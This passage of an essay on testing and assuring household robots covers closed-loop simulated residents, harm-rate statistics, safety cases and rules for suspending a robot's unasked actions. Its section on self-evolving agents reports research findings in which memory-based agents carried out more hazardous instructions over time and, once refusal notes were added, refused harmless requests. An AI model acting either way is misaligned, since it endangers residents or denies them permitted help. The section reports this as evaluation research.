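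$$t = \left(\frac{\sqrt{L/2} + \sqrt{L/2 + 4\varepsilon_0 S}}{2\varepsilon_0}\right)^2, \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

With a starting error rate of 5%, a rise of one percentage point per error and $\delta$ at 0.05, the bound is about 3,300 actions, or 83 days at 40 actions a day. It is loose because the proof uses the starting error rate throughout. If the rate rises as it does in the model, the average is only about 310 actions, or eight days. But the model is probably too pessimistic about real homes, because it includes no way for the robot to recover. In a real home, a resident who puts the bowl back also returns the kitchen to a state familiar to the robot.

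The assumption about goals fails when help changes what people want to do. Patel and Chernova describe someone who is always in a hurry and makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the cook may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead. A robot trained on the old breakfasts hasn't learned to help make one, so it is less useful than it could be. This error doesn't necessarily make the robot look better than it is, because a recording also leaves out the value of the omelette.

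Changes in routine can be dangerous too. If the robot starts bringing the older resident's breakfast to her armchair, she may stop sitting at the kitchen table, where she used to see her pill organiser each morning, and forget to take her pills. A recording from before the robot arrived could not reveal this problem. Neither could a log of what the robot moved, because the organiser is still in its usual place.

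### A simulated resident who reacts

In a closed-loop evaluation, real or simulated people react to what the robot does. Patel and Chernova built one in the household simulator VirtualHome, with three households that each have one resident who follows a routine based on crowdsourced data. The robot can only move objects, and it watches for five days before it starts to act. Its software retrains every five days on everything that has happened, including the effects of the robot's own moves.

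Each robot was tested with two kinds of simulated resident. The first is scripted and keeps to the recorded routine. She skips any move the robot has already made, and if something isn't where she expects, she fetches it from where the robot left it. The second is played by a language model (GPT-4o-mini). When the robot moves an object in a way she hadn't planned, she can leave it where the robot put it, put it back, or take it straight to where she will need it next.

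To illustrate the measures, suppose a resident would have made 100 moves without the robot. With the robot, she skips 30 of them, makes 60 as usual, and for the other 10 has to collect the object from an unexpected place. She also makes 12 extra moves to undo things the robot did.

- Net actions saved is the number of skipped moves minus the number of extra ones, here 30 − 12, or 18% of the original 100.
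- Perturbed actions are the moves that started from an unexpected place, here 10%.
- The F1 score counts the 30 skipped moves as correct predictions, the 10 perturbed and 12 undone ones as false alarms, and the 60 ordinary ones as misses. That gives $2 \times 30/(2 \times 30 + 22 + 60)$, or 0.42.

Patel and Chernova compared their goal-based method, GAP, with SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, which predict moves directly, and with a plain language model. They also included an oracle as an upper limit. It is given every future move and acts one ten-minute step ahead.

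| Method | F1 on recordings | F1, scripted user | F1, language-model user | Net saved, scripted user | Net saved, language-model user | Perturbed, language-model user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 16.6% | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 | 20.3% | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Plain language model | – | 0.310 | 0.076 | 19.5% | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP | – | 0.452 | 0.388 | 30.8% | 17.7% | 11.7% |
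| Oracle | – | 0.651 | 0.617 | 51.3% | 44.4% | 8.2% |

A net saving of −159.9% means that a resident who would have made 100 moves alone made about 260 with STREAK's help, mostly to undo STREAK's work. This happened even though Patel and Chernova had limited STREAK to two actions per ten-minute step to stop its behaviour from spiralling. Yet STREAK had the lowest share of perturbed moves of any method except the oracle, which would look good in isolation, so the two measures make sense only when read together.

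STREAK scored slightly higher than SLaTe-PRO on the recordings but far lower with the language-model user. Offline scores can therefore rank systems in the wrong order as well as overstate their performance. The choice of simulated user also matters a lot, since STREAK was again slightly ahead with the scripted user.

A robot can save work on average and still make more work for one household. SLaTe-PRO's average saving was 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points across the three households, so it must have made more work than it saved in at least one of them. GAP was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, but it achieved only about 40% of the oracle's saving. Even the oracle, which knows the future, can't save everything because people often make several moves within ten minutes. It also perturbed 8.2% of moves, so some of the 11.7% that GAP perturbed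 may come from how the test works and not from bad predictions.

Some of the lost performance came from training on a home that the robot had rearranged. With the scripted user, GAP saved 36.1% when it only observed until the last five days, and 30.8% when it acted and retrained throughout. Patel and Chernova also tested training only on the resident's own moves and the robot moves she accepted, but this lowered the net saving by 14.3 percentage points and raised the share of perturbed moves by 19.1 points. They suggest that leaving out the robot's mistakes made the training data even less like the home where the robot was working.

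This is good evidence that offline scores are a poor guide to how well a robot will help, but it doesn't show that GAP is safe. GAP saved the most moves when it considered any placement with an estimated probability of at least 10%, although it also weighed timing and past acceptance before acting. With the language-model user, 62% of the moves meant to help with the resident's current goal were right, as were 53% of those that prepared for a later one. In the example household, even putting towels back on their usual shelf required a 90% chance of being right. GAP can act on much weaker evidence in the simulation because most mistakes there mean one extra move for the resident.

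### What the simulated residents leave out

The simulation involved no real people, gave every action about the same cost, and did not measure injury. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model. A newer one might react more sensibly, but it's unclear whether that would raise or lower the robots' scores.

The instructions to the simulated resident seem a bigger limitation than the model's age. The software tells her about each unexpected move as soon as the robot makes it, and tells her that she won't need anything that isn't in her plan for the next two hours. If the robot puts the organiser in the cupboard at 8 p.m. and her tablets are due at 8 a.m., she may well leave it there. In the morning, the simulation has her collect it from the cupboard and counts one perturbed move. A real woman with a walking frame might not have noticed the move, might not remember the tablets without seeing the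 box, and might not be able to reach the shelf.

Designers could build those limits into a simulated resident. She would notice only some of the robot's moves, forget things out of sight, and be unable to reach high shelves. The test would count missed doses, stretches with one hand off the frame, and objects left in her path. Designers should also include days that break the routine, such as a Saturday when the grandchild stays at home, and report results for the worst household as well as the average.

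Designers would have to try a range of values for how often the simulated resident fails to notice a move. If the robot hides the organiser at any plausible value, that is enough reason to reject it. A good score would be weaker evidence, because the simulated resident may still differ from the real one in some way that matters. After a good score, designers could run a trial at home in which the robot announces its moves but doesn't make them. The older resident could then object to the robot putting her tablets in the cupboard before it did so, although the trial couldn't show how her habits would change once the robot began to act.

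### Testing again after the robot has learned

A robot that passes its tests on the day of sale may behave differently after a month of learning. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied software agents that keep notes on tasks they have done and consult the three most relevant notes before each new task. The underlying language model never changes. In the household part of the study, the agents built up notes from harmless chores only, then received hazardous SafeAgentBench instructions, which a safe agent should refuse.

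All seven models carried out more of the hazardous instructions after learning from a fixed set of notes, with increases of 3 to 12 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also let agents add notes as they worked. To check whether the longer text alone caused the increases, they replaced the notes with extra general instructions of the same length.

| Model | Hazardous instructions carried out before learning | With longer instructions in place of notes | After learning |
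|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

The content of the notes therefore seems to be the cause. Notes on finished chores describe how to do things but not when to stop. Zhao and colleagues examined household cases in which GPT-4o had switched from safe to unsafe behavior. They attributed 53% to notes about steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something, and 21% to generic routines for opening things and putting things away. In the remaining 26%, the notes had mainly helped the model produce correctly formatted commands, so it could finish tasks it had previously failed to complete. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that last share was 39%. So part of the decline in safety came from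 greater competence, which doesn't make the robot any less dangerous to the people living with it.

The decline came early and didn't reverse. When the agents' notes also included refusals of harmful tasks, the agents behaved more safely but began to refuse harmless requests.

People gave these agents their dangerous tasks, so the study doesn't measure how agents choose their own. The mechanism could easily apply to a robot that chooses its own tasks, because its memory would consist mostly of things it did. If it rightly leaves a jigsaw alone, there may be nothing to record. The desk robot that kept notes on one person's breakfasts showed a similar drift over five days, as it got better at helping but worse at holding back when it should.

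Designers should keep a fixed set of test situations and run them on a copy of the robot's current memory, starting in the first week of use. The set should include many situations in which the right choice is to do nothing. If the robot does worse than it did on the day of sale, the software can restore an earlier version of the memory.

### Counting hours without harm

In Rachman and colleagues' example, a robot makes 10,000 movements a day. At 99% reliability, 100 of them would be mistakes. Most would be trivial, such as putting a spoon down crooked, but if one mistake in 10,000 seriously hurt somebody, the robot would cause a serious injury about every 100 days. Testers therefore need to estimate the rate of serious harm directly, and the usual evidence is a long period in which none occurred.

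Suppose serious harm happens at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and one hour's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is

$$P(\text{no harm in } n \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

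After a robot has run for 300 hours without causing serious harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious harm is still one per 100 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours, testers need 30,000 hours without serious harm, which 100 homes could provide by running the robot for 10 hours a day for 30 days. If one serious harm occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours.

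A rate of one serious harm per 10,000 hours may not be good enough. A single home would have one about every 2.7 years, and if the company sold 100,000 robots, there could be 100 a day. Showing that the average home would go at least 50 years without a serious harm would take a year and a half of testing in the same 100 homes.

A robot that meets the safety limit can also easily fail this kind of test. If it truly caused one harm per 20,000 hours, half the permitted maximum rate, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without causing any. That gives companies a reason to dispute whether a particular harm counts. They should write down what counts before the trial begins, including harm that appears later, such as the effects of a missed dose.

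The calculation assumes that testers notice every serious harm. If they learn of only 30% of them, the testing needed to support a limit of one per 10,000 hours rises from 30,000 hours to 100,000. Older people also fall and forget to take tablets in homes without a robot, so a fall during the trial proves little without a comparison group. Suppose people like the older resident miss two doses a month on average, and the robot raises that to three. A month-long trial with about 40 homes that have the robot and 40 that don't would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if missed doses are independent of each other. In practice, it would probably need more homes, because some people forget far more often than others. A trial of this size could measure missed doses, but the strokes they might cause are too rare.

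### When the hours no longer count

The 30,000 hours are evidence about the software that ran during them. If the company releases an update every two weeks, 100 homes give each version only 14,000 hours, enough to show a rate below about one per 4,700 hours. Some updates, such as a new voice, are harmless, but others, such as a lower confidence threshold, can change how often the robot moves a walking frame. Combining the hours from two versions is reasonable only if someone can show that the update doesn't affect what the robot chooses to do or how it moves.

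Testing is harder when the robot learns. GAP retrains every five days, so a robot that runs 10 hours a day spends only 50 hours on each version. After the first retraining, the robots in 100 homes run 100 different versions. Their combined record is evidence about the learning process, but any one robot could still have learned something dangerous.

The risk also varies between homes. If five of the 100 homes include someone who uses a walking frame, those five provide only 1,500 hours. Even if nobody is seriously harmed in that time, the rate of serious harm for such people could still be one per 500 hours, or one every 50 days. The average across all 100 homes could look reassuring only because the robot was unlikely to hurt anyone in the other 95.

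Running the trial for longer doesn't solve this. Suppose that 3% of homes have some feature that leads the robot to hurt somebody, such as medicine kept in a biscuit tin. A sample of 100 homes has about a 5% chance of including none of them. So even if every robot ran for years without hurting anyone, the robot could still be dangerous in 3% of all homes. Testers need more homes, deliberately chosen for their differences. They also need more time in each home, because a thirty-day trial can miss Christmas, a stay in hospital or a change of prescription.

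### Arguing from the evidence

No single test can show whether a robot is safe enough, so engineers in industries such as railways and medical devices combine test results in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building safety cases for autonomous machines.

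Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, cover the machine as a whole. Their method has eight stages:

1. Define what the machine does on its own, and the conditions in which it may do so.
2. Identify dangerous combinations of situation and decision.
3. Define how the machine must operate to keep those combinations safe.
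4. Turn this into detailed safety requirements.
5. Justify the design against them.
6. Look for new failures that the design introduces.
7. Show that the machine stays safe outside its intended conditions.
8. Test or prove that it meets the requirements.

A description of the conditions can leave out details that matter. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose designers list "doors" but not what the doors are made of, although some sensors can't detect translucent doors. They also recommend listing children and adults separately where the difference affects safety. For the older resident's home, "adults" is still too broad, because one adult there uses a walking frame and the other doesn't.

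SACE suits robots that choose their own chores because it describes each danger as a combination of a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision. In this household, for example, the robot might be clearing the table after breakfast while today's compartment of the organiser is still full, and decide to put the organiser away.

The stage about unintended conditions is just as relevant. A week with a guest in the spare room, or the older resident's return from hospital with new tablets, may fall outside what the designers planned for. The robot must detect that it has left its intended conditions and switch to low-risk behaviour, which could mean carrying out only direct requests. It could also hand decisions to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention and lose their skills without practice. They cite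 experiments in which drivers who took over from an autonomous car needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily again.

SACE doesn't cover everything this household needs, because it takes the definition of "safe enough" as given and covers only work done before the robot goes into use. Hawkins and colleagues do note that the people who bear a risk often aren't the ones who decide that it is acceptable. Here, engineers would decide how many missed doses an older woman should put up with.

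*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a companion method for the parts of a machine that learn from data. Engineers start with a safety requirement for the whole machine and turn it into one they can test on the learned component. For example, if the robot must never move medicine unasked, the part that recognises objects might have to flag the organiser as possible medicine in at least 999 of 1,000 pictures, including ones in which a newspaper half covers it. The engineers then justify the training data, the learning, the checks on the finished model, and its installation in the machine. The paperwork is substantial. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

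AMLAS deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. It fits the part of the robot that recognises objects, but it is much less suited to the part that predicts what the older resident will want next, which retrains every few days. That prediction part is also the one most likely to make the robot put her tablets in a cupboard.

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023), on a safety case for a robot at a British nuclear site, found that existing methods work for a robot with some autonomy but leave a gap when safety depends partly on the robot's own decisions. The approach available now gives up some of the benefits of autonomy. For a home robot, this suggests basing the safety argument as far as possible on fixed permissions rather than on the robot's judgement.

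### A safety case for one household

The main claim should be narrow. For this household, it could be that the robot, running its present software, may do four things unasked over the next three months: wipe clear surfaces, vacuum, put the milk back in the fridge and return towels to their usual shelf. "Safe enough" could mean that the older resident misses no more doses and has no more falls than before, and can still find her things without help.

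| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It never moves medicine or the walking frame unasked | A check of every combination of its permission rules; recognition tests with her own organiser and frame | Medicine in a container it doesn't recognise |
| It moves safely around everyone | Tests of the safety filter and the stop button; trials in a furnished test home | A camera fault could defeat several protections at once |
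| Residents can find and reach whatever it moves | Closed-loop tests with a forgetful simulated resident; a one-month trial with weekly visits | She may not notice or mention a problem |
| It stops acting unasked when conditions change | Staged tests with a guest, moved furniture and a new tablet time | Some changes are invisible, such as a new prescription |
| It stays this safe as it learns | The same tests on a copy of its memory every week | It could learn something the tests don't cover |

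*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes work with Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Researchers verified properties of its decision-making using model checking, which systematically searches the states a system can reach. Users could also build new behaviours for the robot from existing ones. A home robot with this feature would need to be checked again after each addition.

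*The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) reports trials of how a wheeled TIAGo robot moves around people in a home-like setting. The planning software estimates where a person will walk and gives priority to routes with a high chance of success. When no route is safe enough, the robot may wait or ask the person to move aside. It worked safely even when people didn't move as predicted, but the paper gives no failure rate or number of trials. Asking someone to step aside is also riskier when she uses a walking frame, so with the older resident the robot should always wait.

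The sub-claim about medicine is the best supported of the five, because it depends on a fixed rule and on recognising an object. The sub-claim about finding things is the weakest, because nobody has validated the simulation of a forgetful resident and a month in one home is a short trial. Limiting the robot to towels and milk makes this weakness tolerable, since a misplaced towel rarely causes harm, but the evidence wouldn't justify letting the robot tidy the kitchen table.

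*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists complaints that safety cases suffer from confirmation bias, handle uncertainty badly, offer little guidance on building a good argument, and depend on a strong regulatory culture. Confirmation bias is a serious worry when the company that sells the robot also writes the argument. The column of doubts partly remedies this if someone who gains nothing from the sale fills it in. The older resident should also be able to read and reject the case, so it should fit on a page or two.

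York's more recent BIG argument, described in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, covers the social setting as well as the technology. That scope seems right here, because whether the older resident misses a dose depends on her habits and her partner's attention as much as on the robot.

### Withdrawing permission to act unasked

A safety case can become false after the robot is installed in a home. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends attaching measurable indicators to parts of the argument, an idea already in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. *ACCESS* (2024) describes how software could automatically re-evaluate a safety case using data collected during use. For a home robot, each indicator needs a limit, and the robot should lose some or all of its permission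 to act unasked when that limit is crossed.

| Trigger | What the robot loses | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| It moves medicine, the walking frame or anything else on the "never" list | All unrequested actions | Someone finds and fixes the cause, and the older resident agrees |
| A fall or missed dose within a day of an unrequested move that could have contributed | All unrequested actions | A review of the log finds no connection, or a fix |
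| Residents reverse eight or more moves in a week | All unrequested moves of objects | A review of what they reversed and why |
| Someone can't find an object that the robot moved | Unrequested moves of that kind of object | The person it belongs to agrees |
| An update or retraining affects how it chooses chores | All unrequested actions | It passes the original tests again |
| New medicine, a hospital stay or a new person in the home | All unrequested actions | An adult updates the protected objects and permissions |
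| The same model causes serious harm in another home | All unrequested actions, in every home | The company shows that the cause is absent or fixed |

The limit of eight reversals is set for a robot that makes 40 moves a day, or 280 a week. If residents normally reverse 1% of moves, they would reach the limit by chance about once every two years. If the rate rose to 5%, they would reach it in about 97% of weeks. A household where the robot moves fewer things would need a lower limit.

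A low number of complaints can also mean that the older resident has given up correcting the robot or can't reach what it moved. So once a month, a relative or care worker could ask her to find, without help, five things she uses often. If she can't find one of them and the log shows that the robot moved it, the robot has failed, even if there have been few complaints.

Suspicion should be enough to withdraw the robot's permission to do a task unasked. If the older resident doesn't take her tablets on a day when the robot cleared the table, nobody should have to prove a connection before it stops tidying. A mistaken suspension means a few days of extra housework. The robot also shouldn't restore its own permissions after a week without problems, because a week in which it did nothing unasked provides no evidence about what it would do if permitted.

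Suspending the robot's unasked actions can create a danger if the household has come to rely on one of them, such as putting the walking frame back beside the armchair every evening. The residents should turn such a chore into a scheduled request as soon as they start to depend on it. The robot can then keep doing it during a suspension, unless the chore caused the problem that led to the suspension. In that case, the robot should tell the older resident and her partner that evening that somebody else has to bring the frame.
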